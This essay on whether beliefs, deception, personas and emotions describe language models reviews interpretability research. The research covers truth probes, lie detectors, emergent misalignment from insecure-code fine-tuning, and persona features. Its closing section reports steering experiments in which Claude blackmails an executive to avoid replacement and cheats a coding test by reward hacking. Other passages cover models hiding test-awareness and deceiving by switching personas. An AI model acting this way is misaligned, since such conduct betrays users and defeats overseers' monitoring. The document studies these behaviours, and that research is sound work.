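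Geiger and colleagues also rely on generalisation, but they don't use it to narrow the definition of implementation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network may implement every algorithm for its task, and they ask which of these descriptions explain anything. Suppose a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results. She should be able to do the same with arrows if she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. Geiger and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a language model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers. Finding the relevant variables with linear maps helped to predict whether the model would still answer correctly when, for instance, the currency changed. Their concession about implementation is a large one, but it turns the argument towards something that researchers can test.

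### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps don't remove the problem. They tested a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Neither English nor the models they tested follow this rule.

A simplified case with two numbers shows how the hypothesis could pass anyway. Suppose the first number records gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the model never uses it for verbs. The second controls the verb, which is singular below 0 and plural above it. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5), and the same phrase with "woman" gives (1, −0.5). A swap along the diagonal direction u = (0.71, 0.71) replaces the "man" phrase's component along u with the "woman" phrase's, which is larger by about 1.41. This adds 1.41u, or (1, 1), and gives (0,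 0.5). The model now prefers "are", although both phrases are singular, because the swap turned a gender difference that the model ignores into a change in the second number, which controls the verb.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature* and found one in Pythia-1b. They then examined a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama 3.1 8B uses a variable for carrying the 1. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. They couldn't find such a variable using rotations. They did find one in two dimensions using a slightly more flexible linear map, but deleting those dimensions only reduced Llama's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that Llama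 doesn't use those dimensions to carry.

*Parasite Features* also tests ordinary agreement, as in "the keys are". In that case, the direction that separated the inputs could line up with the direction that changed the verb. For both parasite features, the two directions were at right angles. Right angles are a useful warning sign of a parasite, but the definition also requires the directions to be causally unrelated in the model, and the paper defines "unrelated" only informally. Everyone already knows whether gender and verb form are related, but a researcher might not know the answer in a less familiar case.

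### What a passed test would show

The hypothesis "this site carries X + Y" passes these tests if a simple map fits between the site's activations and X + Y, the map still fits when the inputs change in irrelevant ways, and deleting the site damages the ability being studied. The higher-level description is then true of the network, and we know which activations make it true.

The higher-level description is still needed once the activations are known. Very different inputs, such as (4, 5, 7) and (8, 1, 2), should put the site into states that the map translates as 9, and a list of those states would leave out what they have in common, as Kitcher argued about molecular accounts of cell division. Williams and colleagues take causal abstraction to formalise the idea that descriptions at different levels can serve different purposes. The map resembles the bridge principles discussed for biology,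 but it holds for only one network. This is something like the local reduction that Kim was willing to accept, and it counts against eliminating the higher-level term, because the term turns out to refer to something.

However, "X + Y" is not a psychological term. A passed test supports whichever description the researcher tested, and so far researchers have mostly tested descriptions of algorithms.

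### Why beliefs are harder to test than sums

Some psychological hypotheses are almost as easy to test as hypotheses about arithmetic. In the Sally-Anne story, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is away. A researcher could look for a site in the model that represents where Sally thinks the marble is, then replace its activations with those from a version in which Sally watches the move. If the hypothesis is right, the model's answer about where Sally will look should change from the basket to the box. The researcher can predict this change because the story determines what Sally should believe. The test only addresses whether the model represents Sally's belief, not whether the model has beliefs of its own.

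When the description concerns the model's own beliefs, a researcher can predict the effect of a swap only if she knows what the source input makes the model believe. Arithmetic fixes X + Y at 9 for the input (4, 5, 7), but no comparable rule gives the model's belief about the capital of Australia after it has read a particular page. Classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones are only a partial substitute. Geiger and colleagues simplify their examples by stipulating what the inputs and outputs mean, but in the case of belief, that meaning is much of what is in dispute.

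Beliefs and desires also produce behaviour only in combination, as when someone takes an umbrella because they believe it is raining and want to stay dry. The high-level model therefore needs several psychological variables, and a failed prediction doesn't show which of them was wrong. There is also no complete list of the behaviour that a desire should affect. A researcher can test all 1,000 sums of three numbers from 1 to 10, but "wants to please the user" applies to an indefinite range of conversations, and in most of them it doesn't predict a particular reply.

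Finally, beliefs can be false, but if we require a high-level model to match the network exactly, we can't describe the network as mistaken. Suppose a network compares faces correctly except for one pair of different faces, which it treats as the same. We could say that it misrepresents that pair, but a high-level model whose variable means "same, or this particular pair" would fit the network perfectly, and under that model the network makes no mistake. To say that the network is wrong, we have to prefer the simpler, slightly less accurate description, perhaps because it predicts new cases better or because something in training corrects the error. The standard of correctness is obvious for sums, but for a language model's beliefs, someone has to supply and defend a standard before a swap can count as evidence for or against them.

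## Do beliefs, intentions and deception correspond to anything inside a language model?

Researchers can test for a belief by swapping activations only if some of the activations carry it. A psychological state might match one variable inside the model, but it might also be a combination of simpler states, take several overlapping forms, or match nothing at all. People who hope to detect deception from a model's internals often assume that each state has one matching variable, which a good enough probe would find.

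### One variable, several or none

Refusal is the best example of a psychological description that matches a single variable inside a model. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues recorded chat models' activations on harmful and harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Removing this direction from the activations made the models mostly comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For these models, a reading along one direction could replace "it has decided to refuse", though the reading doesn't show what the model objected to. Refusal may also have a simpler internal form than most psychological states, because developers train models to refuse.

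Deception seems to be a combination of internal states rather than a single one. To deceive someone on purpose, a model needs to represent how things are, represent what the other person will believe after reading its answer, and have a goal that the false belief would serve. A model that has learned to call the sky green in every conversation makes false statements without needing any of these. A deception detector would therefore have to find all three and check how they work together.

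A probe for falsehood can't detect all deception on its own, because people can deceive without lying. Someone who ate the last biscuit might say, truthfully, that she saw the dog in the kitchen. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceived with misleading statements that were not false. A probe that detects only signs of falsehood would miss such cases.

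A model might also store one fact in several ways and use a different one depending on how someone phrases the question. Yavuz found that either of two separate sets of neurons could switch a model's answer, which suggests something like this. A researcher who found and deleted one version of the fact could wrongly conclude that the model no longer had the belief.

Dennett's chess program that wants to get its queen out early is the standard example of a psychological state with no counterpart inside the system. He used it in 1977, in a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, to argue that a system can have an attitude it doesn't represent. This description was useful because opponents could count on chasing the program's queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "get the queen out early". A scoring rule could produce the habit if, for example, it gave a point for every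 square the program's pieces could reach. A queen in the open can reach more squares than any other piece, so the search would tend to bring it out.

The programmer of such a machine can explain the habit, and can weaken it by giving fewer points for reachable squares, although this will also change how the program uses its rooks and bishops. But she can't point to a variable that holds the program's opinion about its queen. Looking for one would be similar to a mistake Gilbert Ryle described in *The Concept of Mind*, where a visitor sees a university's colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. If a model's deceptiveness were tacit in this way, researchers might still explain it, but they couldn't build a detector that simply monitored for it.

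### Four conditions for a belief

Researchers have looked for belief more than any other psychological state. In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers named the wider project *propositional interpretability*. It aims to compile a running log of a system's attitudes from its internals, with entries such as "believes that the flight leaves at nine" and "wants the user to book it". Each entry must specify both a proposition and the system's attitude to it, such as believing it or only considering it, so finding a feature for flights would not be enough.

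Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts. Suppose someone announces a probability x that it will rain, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If she really thinks the probability is p, she can expect to earn

1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

dollars. This is highest when x = p, so she does best by being honest. The method doesn't work on language models, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore recommend looking inside the model, and propose four conditions that a representation should meet to count as a belief:

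- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent verdicts on related sentences. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work for combinations of sentences joined by "and" or "or".
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
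- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. To test accuracy, researchers need questions with settled answers, but on those questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. They can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should treat "even" and "odd" as opposites. However, the opinions of most people in the West are also fairly coherent, so a representation of those opinions could pass the coherence test too.

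Changing the context is another way to test whether a probe's outputs are coherent. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes experiments that place an affirmed or negated premise before the sentence being tested. If the premise is relevant to the sentence, the probe's output should change accordingly. A probe whose outputs are incoherent hasn't revealed what the model believes.

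Use is the hardest condition to test. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain, and a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. But beliefs affect behaviour only in combination with goals, and a model with the goal of misleading people would use the same true belief very differently.

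Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they include uniformity partly for the researcher's convenience. A model could keep track of the truth differently for each subject. They would then accept that it has beliefs in some sense, but not that it has a single representation of belief. So a lack of uniformity is a problem for building a lie detector, but it is weak evidence that a model has no beliefs.

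### What truth probes found

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and the probes did very well on statements like those in their training data. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels by looking for a representation in which a statement and its negation are opposites. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods (on LLaMA 30b, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post about the work) and found that both failed in basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". Adding negations to one set of common facts reduced their probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing.

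*Truth is Universal* offers an explanation and a better probe. Its account has two directions. One tracks whether a sentence is true. The other also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation, so that in effect it tracks whether the sentence would be true without the "not". In a simplified version with one number for each direction, the activations would look like this:

| Sentence | True? | True without "not"? | Sum |
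|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Madrid is the capital of France | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Madrid is not the capital of France | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Training a probe only on sentences without "not" doesn't favour one column over another. If the probe learns the sum, it will be perfect on those sentences and useless on negated ones, and if it learns the "true without 'not'" column, it will get every negated sentence wrong. This can't fully explain the failures of Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which still did badly after some training on other negated sentences. But a classifier based on the two-direction account did much better, with 94% accuracy at separating simple true and false statements and 95% at detecting more complicated, realistic lies.

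Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had already found that the direction separating true statements from false ones can differ even between closely related kinds of statement, such as positive and negated sentences about cities. They also found that larger models represent truth more clearly, and that changing the representation can change whether a model calls a statement true. This last result satisfies part of the use condition, but only for a model asked to judge statements. It doesn't show that the same representation guides the model when it gives travel advice.

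The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Did you lie?* compares models told to lie with 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning confirmed that they knew the truth. Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when the models had been told to lie. But detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The detectors may have partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie, or the training may have changed how the models represented the truth. Either way, these detectors are not yet a general method for reading a model's beliefs.

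### The case for language-model minds

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but that it is still open whether models act in the organised way that beliefs and desires require.

They take five conditions for representation from competing philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all of them. The models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the model does, support ordinary patterns of reasoning and mirror the structure of what they represent. These states also result from selection, because training keeps the weights that reduce errors, much as evolution keeps useful traits.

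Othello-GPT is a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet it learned to produce legal moves. The researchers used probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The probes might have been computing the board themselves from a record of the moves in the activations, so the researchers also edited the activations to change the contents of a square. The model's predictions then changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves. When the researchers left out all the training games that began with one of them, the model still played games with that opening equally well.

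This is good evidence for a representation of the board, but two later findings complicate it. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes work much better if they are used to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A researcher's concepts can therefore hide a representation or make it look more complicated than it is. Other researchers concluded that the model computes its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this may make the model's behaviour less psychological.

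How much a language model's actions reveal about its beliefs depends partly on one's theory of belief. Interpretationists, such as Dennett, judge by behaviour, whereas representationalists, such as Fodor, also require internal states that play the right roles. Coding agents give interpretationists a lot of evidence, since they break a task into steps, write programs, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But many start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Their goals also come from the user's instructions, though this isn't a very persuasive reason to deny that they have desires, because employees also take goals from their employers and still want things.

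Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to say what it believes or wants. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the inconsistent answers, and the model might not believe everything it writes. The second reply needs evidence from the model's internals, since otherwise we could use it to explain away any behaviour. This is one reason they expect representationalists, who can draw on researchers' complete access to those internals, to settle the question more easily.

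### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that access to a model's internals will settle much about whether it has beliefs. The usual method is to list the typical features of a belief, find a representation that has them, and call it a belief. Their main objection is that other states also have these features, particularly what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance.

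Suppose the treasurer of a club is budgeting for a new roof. She believes it will cost about £40,000, and would bet on that figure with a friend. But running out of money would be a disaster, so she accepts the highest estimate she has received, £50,000. While she is writing the budget, her acceptance guides what she does, fits with her other assumptions and applies to many decisions. We would have to change the situation to tell that she doesn't believe the higher figure. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, whereas acceptances also depend on what is at stake.

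According to Friedman and Duede, current probes are too coarse to make this distinction. A probe trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false" gives no information about how the model would treat those sentences if the stakes changed. They raise a similar problem about people with fragmented beliefs, who believe one thing in one setting and something else in another.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words become active before it starts the second line. The philosopher Iwan Williams examined whether such features count as intentions. He found that they can be abstract, can concern words at least ten tokens ahead and help produce those words. But the rejected rhyme also keeps influencing the line, which doesn't look like commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan that lets them switch to another if something goes wrong.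 Someone who takes the train because she could still get a bus if the train were cancelled does intend to take the train. The activations for one couplet may not be enough to distinguish a sensible back-up plan from a lack of commitment.

Some would start by studying the model's behaviour, following Krakauer and colleagues' argument about neuroscience. They would vary the model's training and instructions, the kinds of request it receives, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see. They think researchers could answer many practical questions this way without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

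The obvious reply is that different internal states can produce the same behaviour. Suppose two travel assistants tell a customer that her flight leaves at ten when it leaves at nine. One has misread the timetable, and the other has read it correctly and wants her to miss the flight. Further questions might expose the second assistant, but a good enough deceiver will answer them as the mistaken assistant would, especially if it can tell when someone is testing it. Friedman and Duede themselves mention that models may behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them.

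Their objection is strongest against probes used in a single setting. A researcher could run the same probe on the treasurer's question at high and low stakes, keeping the evidence the same. If the representation changed with the stakes and the model acted accordingly, that would suggest acceptance. Such a dataset would be difficult to design, as they point out, but it seems possible. They also want to combine behavioural tests with mechanistic tools, so the disagreement is about which should come first.

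### The global workspace

Psychological theories can also suggest what to look for inside a model. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a study based on global workspace theory, an influential but disputed account of how the brain makes information available for thought and speech. According to the theory, many specialised processes work separately and mostly unconsciously, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where other processes can use it. People can then report this information, hold it in mind deliberately and reason with it.

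Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations with these properties, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with what the model could report. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the activations in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

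J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Here h stands for the activations in the layer under study and h_final for those in the last layer. W is the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. Leaving out some rescaling, W·J·h gives each token a score for how strongly the present activations dispose the model to produce it, now or later. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Averaging lets the lens pick out words the model is ready to use if an occasion arises, not only words it is about to write.

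In one test, researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" ranked first in several layers, although the text Claude produced had nothing to do with fruit. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones.

They also tested whether these representations cause what Claude reports. When Claude had silently chosen soccer as a sport, replacing the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made it report rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among Claude's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then used a separate method to obtain a representation of each concept, and split it into the part the lens could express and the rest. The lens part made up only 6–7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it succeeded in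 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, scaled to the same strength. That remaining effect disappeared when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the lens part at later stages.

The results on verbal report follow partly from the method, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose the directions for their effect on words. Better evidence for the theory comes from properties the directions weren't chosen for. Claude could load them on instruction, as with the fruit. It still wrote fluently when the whole set was suppressed, but struggled with more complex reasoning. Some information also guided Claude without entering the set. When a passage called for an adjective next, Claude supplied one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only if someone had asked Claude to name the part of speech. A model can therefore use information that it isn't ready to report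 at that moment, so researchers asking what it believes can look for the information it uses or the information it is ready to report.

In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested Claude had recognised that it was being tested. Removing those representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour not seen otherwise. Researchers who watched only Claude's ordinary behaviour would have missed this. However, altering activations can also cause behaviour that a model would never produce on its own.

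Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that the study changed while they were discussing it with the researchers, partly because of questions they had asked. In the published version, the researchers acknowledge several differences from the brain. A transformer has no clearly separate processors competing to enter a workspace, and the information sharing they found happens in a single pass through the layers, without the feedback loops that the theory describes. It is also unclear whether anything in the model corresponds to "ignition", the sudden way information is supposed to enter the workspace in a brain. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

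The lens also falls well short of Chalmers's log. It finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token, and it lists words without showing the model's attitudes towards them. The word "fake" might appear because Claude believes it is in a test, because it is considering the possibility, or because it has noticed that a user's story is made up.

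## What do psychological descriptions of language models predict?

A psychological description can be useful even if nobody has found corresponding states inside the system, as when Dennett discusses a chess program described as wanting to get its queen out early. But the description should then predict behaviour that people would not otherwise have expected. Some of the most informative evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a language model to do one thing badly and found that it behaved worse in unrelated conversations.

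### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, on 6,000 examples. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a Python program, and the reply contained code with a security flaw that it didn't mention. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise badly out of line with what its developers intended, and in some it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

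They also ran two controls, one with secure code and one with insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the experiment, notes that neither control produced the effect. So learning to write insecure code isn't enough to make a model malicious in other conversations.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers instead of giving it bad answers to copy. They took this to suggest that training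 drew on something the model had already learned.

### Explanation or hindsight?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain both the effect and the control by asking what sort of character would write such a reply. A programmer who secretly puts a flaw in someone's code may be malicious, but one who supplies a flawed example for a class is helpful. Training on the first kind of reply therefore makes the model's character more like a malicious person, while training on the second doesn't.

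One version of this idea treats fine-tuning as updating on evidence:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model initially gives a 99% probability to its character being a conscientious programmer, 0.9% to a careless one and 0.1% to a malicious one. A conscientious programmer adds an unrequested flaw to one reply in 1,000, a careless one to one in ten, and a malicious one to one in two. After one reply with an unrequested flaw, the probabilities become 41%, 38% and 21%. If the user had asked for the flaw, all three would have supplied it equally often, so the probabilities would not have changed.

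This explanation came a year after the experiment. The idea that language models simulate characters goes back to at least 2022, yet experts surveyed before Betley's team published found the result highly unexpected. Critics also argue that the same idea could have explained the opposite result. Careless or hurried people write most insecure code, so if the model had stayed harmless, someone could have said it was playing a careless programmer.

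If malicious programmers were a hundred times rarer than in the invented figures, a flawed reply would raise their probability to only about 0.3%. That is still more than 200 times its starting value, so the account does predict the direction of the change, but it can't predict the size until someone measures the starting probabilities. We also can't take the arithmetic literally, because it implies that after 6,000 flawed replies the malicious character should be practically certain and a few good replies should make no difference. Wang and colleagues found instead that fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to remove nearly all the misalignment.

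Later results test the account. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to write as if it were the 19th century, even stating that the United States has 38 states. The opposite result would have been much harder to explain, because hardly anyone alive today uses those names. But *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced emergent misalignment. The paper suggests that the model somehow perceives malign intent in these answers. That is possible, but few people would have guessed it, and an account flexible enough to explain this result may be able to explain any result.

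### Inoculation prompting

The account is more convincing when researchers use it to choose an intervention. If training on insecure code does damage because of what the code implies about its writer, changing that implication should prevent the damage. Tan and colleagues tried this by adding a sentence to the *system prompt*, the instructions that come before a conversation, during training and removing it before they tested the model.

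In a simple case, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, which would ordinarily teach it both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers then used the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code, answers that cheated at a task, and unpopular tastes. The prompt almost entirely prevented emergent misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

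Calling a model evil during training can make it less evil afterwards. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play. Praising the performance teaches the child to act, but doesn't encourage bullying the way praise for real bullying would.

Tan and colleagues checked that the meaning of the prompt mattered. A prompt stating that the model's code often had a subtle error worked, but a very similar prompt stating only that users often asked the model for code did not.

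They also offer a less psychological explanation. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's loss, a measure of how surprising each reply is:

loss = −ln P(reply | prompt).

If the system prompt raises the probability of a flawed reply from 1% to 50%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7, and there is less pressure to change the model in ways that affect every conversation. This explanation doesn't refer to malice. A researcher with access to the probabilities could compare prompts by measuring how far each one reduces the loss, which would replace the psychological account in a modest, practical way. But she would still have to think of the prompts, and she could use the idea of a malicious character to decide which ones to try.

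One of their results doesn't easily fit either explanation. A model that had learned to write insecure code under a suitable system prompt could still show broad misalignment when tested with the prompt "You write insecure code". That prompt did not appear in training and contains no instruction to be malicious. Tan and colleagues describe some of these results as mysterious.

### The model and the character

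Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call their wider account the *persona selection model*. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or *personas*, during pre-training, because it has to predict what real people, fictional people and machines will write. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant. In their view, someone who talks to Claude is mostly talking to the Assistant.

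Marks and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a story that one of Anthropic's models continued before post-training. Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. David wants the job, but we have no reason to say that the model does. Marks and colleagues think we should treat the Assistant the same way. They think it is sensible to attribute goals and values to the character, but risky to attribute them to the language model itself.

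A description such as "Claude doesn't want to help with fraud" can reasonably be read as true of the Assistant, the character the model writes. Unlike a character in a novel, though, the Assistant can make decisions that send real emails and delete real files. It can have these effects only because the network represents it and produces text accordingly, so psychological descriptions of the Assistant still depend on facts about the network. Some descriptions also apply more naturally to the model than to the character. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. Similarly, some of the Assistant's stranger mistakes probably come from the limits of the model writing it.

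Marks and colleagues doubt that the Assistant explains all of a model's behaviour, and they describe a range of views about what else might be directing it. At one extreme, the language model is like a *shoggoth*, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, that wears the Assistant as a mask and has alien goals of its own. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. In between, the model might have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play.

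A language model that switches between characters could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice as a liar, or it might switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob doesn't know about them, so a lie detector might find nothing wrong with his answer, even though the system as a whole has misled the user.

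One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text in which the Assistant isn't speaking. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant Claude would work out a probability with dice, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

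This counts against the idea that post-training changes only what the Assistant says. But supporters of the shoggoth view can explain it by saying that the model has acquired preferences of its own, and supporters of the operating-system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters. Until both groups say in advance which results would count against their views, such experiments can't do much to decide between the two views.

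Marks and colleagues also expect their account to become less complete if developers greatly increase post-training. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman levels purely by reinforcement, without human characters to imitate, so a language model could presumably acquire goals the same way. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed their account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Some outside critics think that heavy reinforcement will gradually distort the character until distinguishing it from the model is no longer useful. People might still be able to describe such a system psychologically, but human characters would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

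### Features for personas

The persona account also makes a claim about mechanisms, since a model that becomes malicious by selecting a character should contain some representation of that character. Wang and colleagues looked for one in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. They recorded how active each feature was when the model answered the same questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.
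2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the model with each of these and selected the ten that most affected how often it gave malicious answers.
4. They looked at texts in which those ten were most active and labelled them accordingly.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. When they added its direction to the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. When they subtracted it from the misaligned models, those models gave fewer such answers.

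This feature also helped predict misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already noticeably more active, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Their score rose when the share of bad examples was larger. A psychological judgement based only on the models' answers would have missed the early change, so the mechanistic measure did better here.

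The other features made the psychological account more precise. Many had to do with sarcasm or satire rather than malice. Models trained on obviously terrible advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and gave more absurd or satirical answers, than models trained on subtly wrong advice. Some of the models seem to have been playing someone who gives bad advice as a joke, so "it has become evil" was too crude a description.

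In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four models with publicly available weights. Steering a well-behaved model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web pages for the likely sources of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. This supports the claim that the characters come from pre-training, although finding similar texts doesn't prove that those texts produced the features.

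In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues started from psychological terms for traits such as evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and a tendency to make things up. They extracted a *persona vector* for each trait by comparing a model's activations when it displays the trait with its activations when it doesn't. Marks and colleagues report that adding one of these vectors to a model's activations produces the trait, and that both training and instructions can shift a model along the vector. The same direction can therefore track a trait whether the model acquired it in training or displays it because someone asked. We would expect this if training and instructions both select a character from the same collection.

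### Emotions

The most detailed study of this kind concerns emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with a list of 171 words for emotions and related states, including "happy", "desperate" and "droopy". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that way. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions:

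v(desperate) = average for "desperate" stories − average for all stories.

They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion. The resulting vectors responded to more than emotional words. For example, in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed the activity of the emotion vectors.

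To find out whether the vectors were related to Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating devised to rank chess players by their results against each other. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation for the "hostile" vector was −0.74.

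They then steered Claude while it read half of the activities and left it unsteered for the other half. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had been equally likely to choose or reject an activity, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile".

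The researchers also steered Claude in situations where it might behave badly. In one, Claude plays an assistant at a company and learns from emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. This test used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. In another, Claude has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can admit that it can't meet the requirement or engage in *reward hacking*, which here means writing a program that passes the tests without properly doing the job.

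| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

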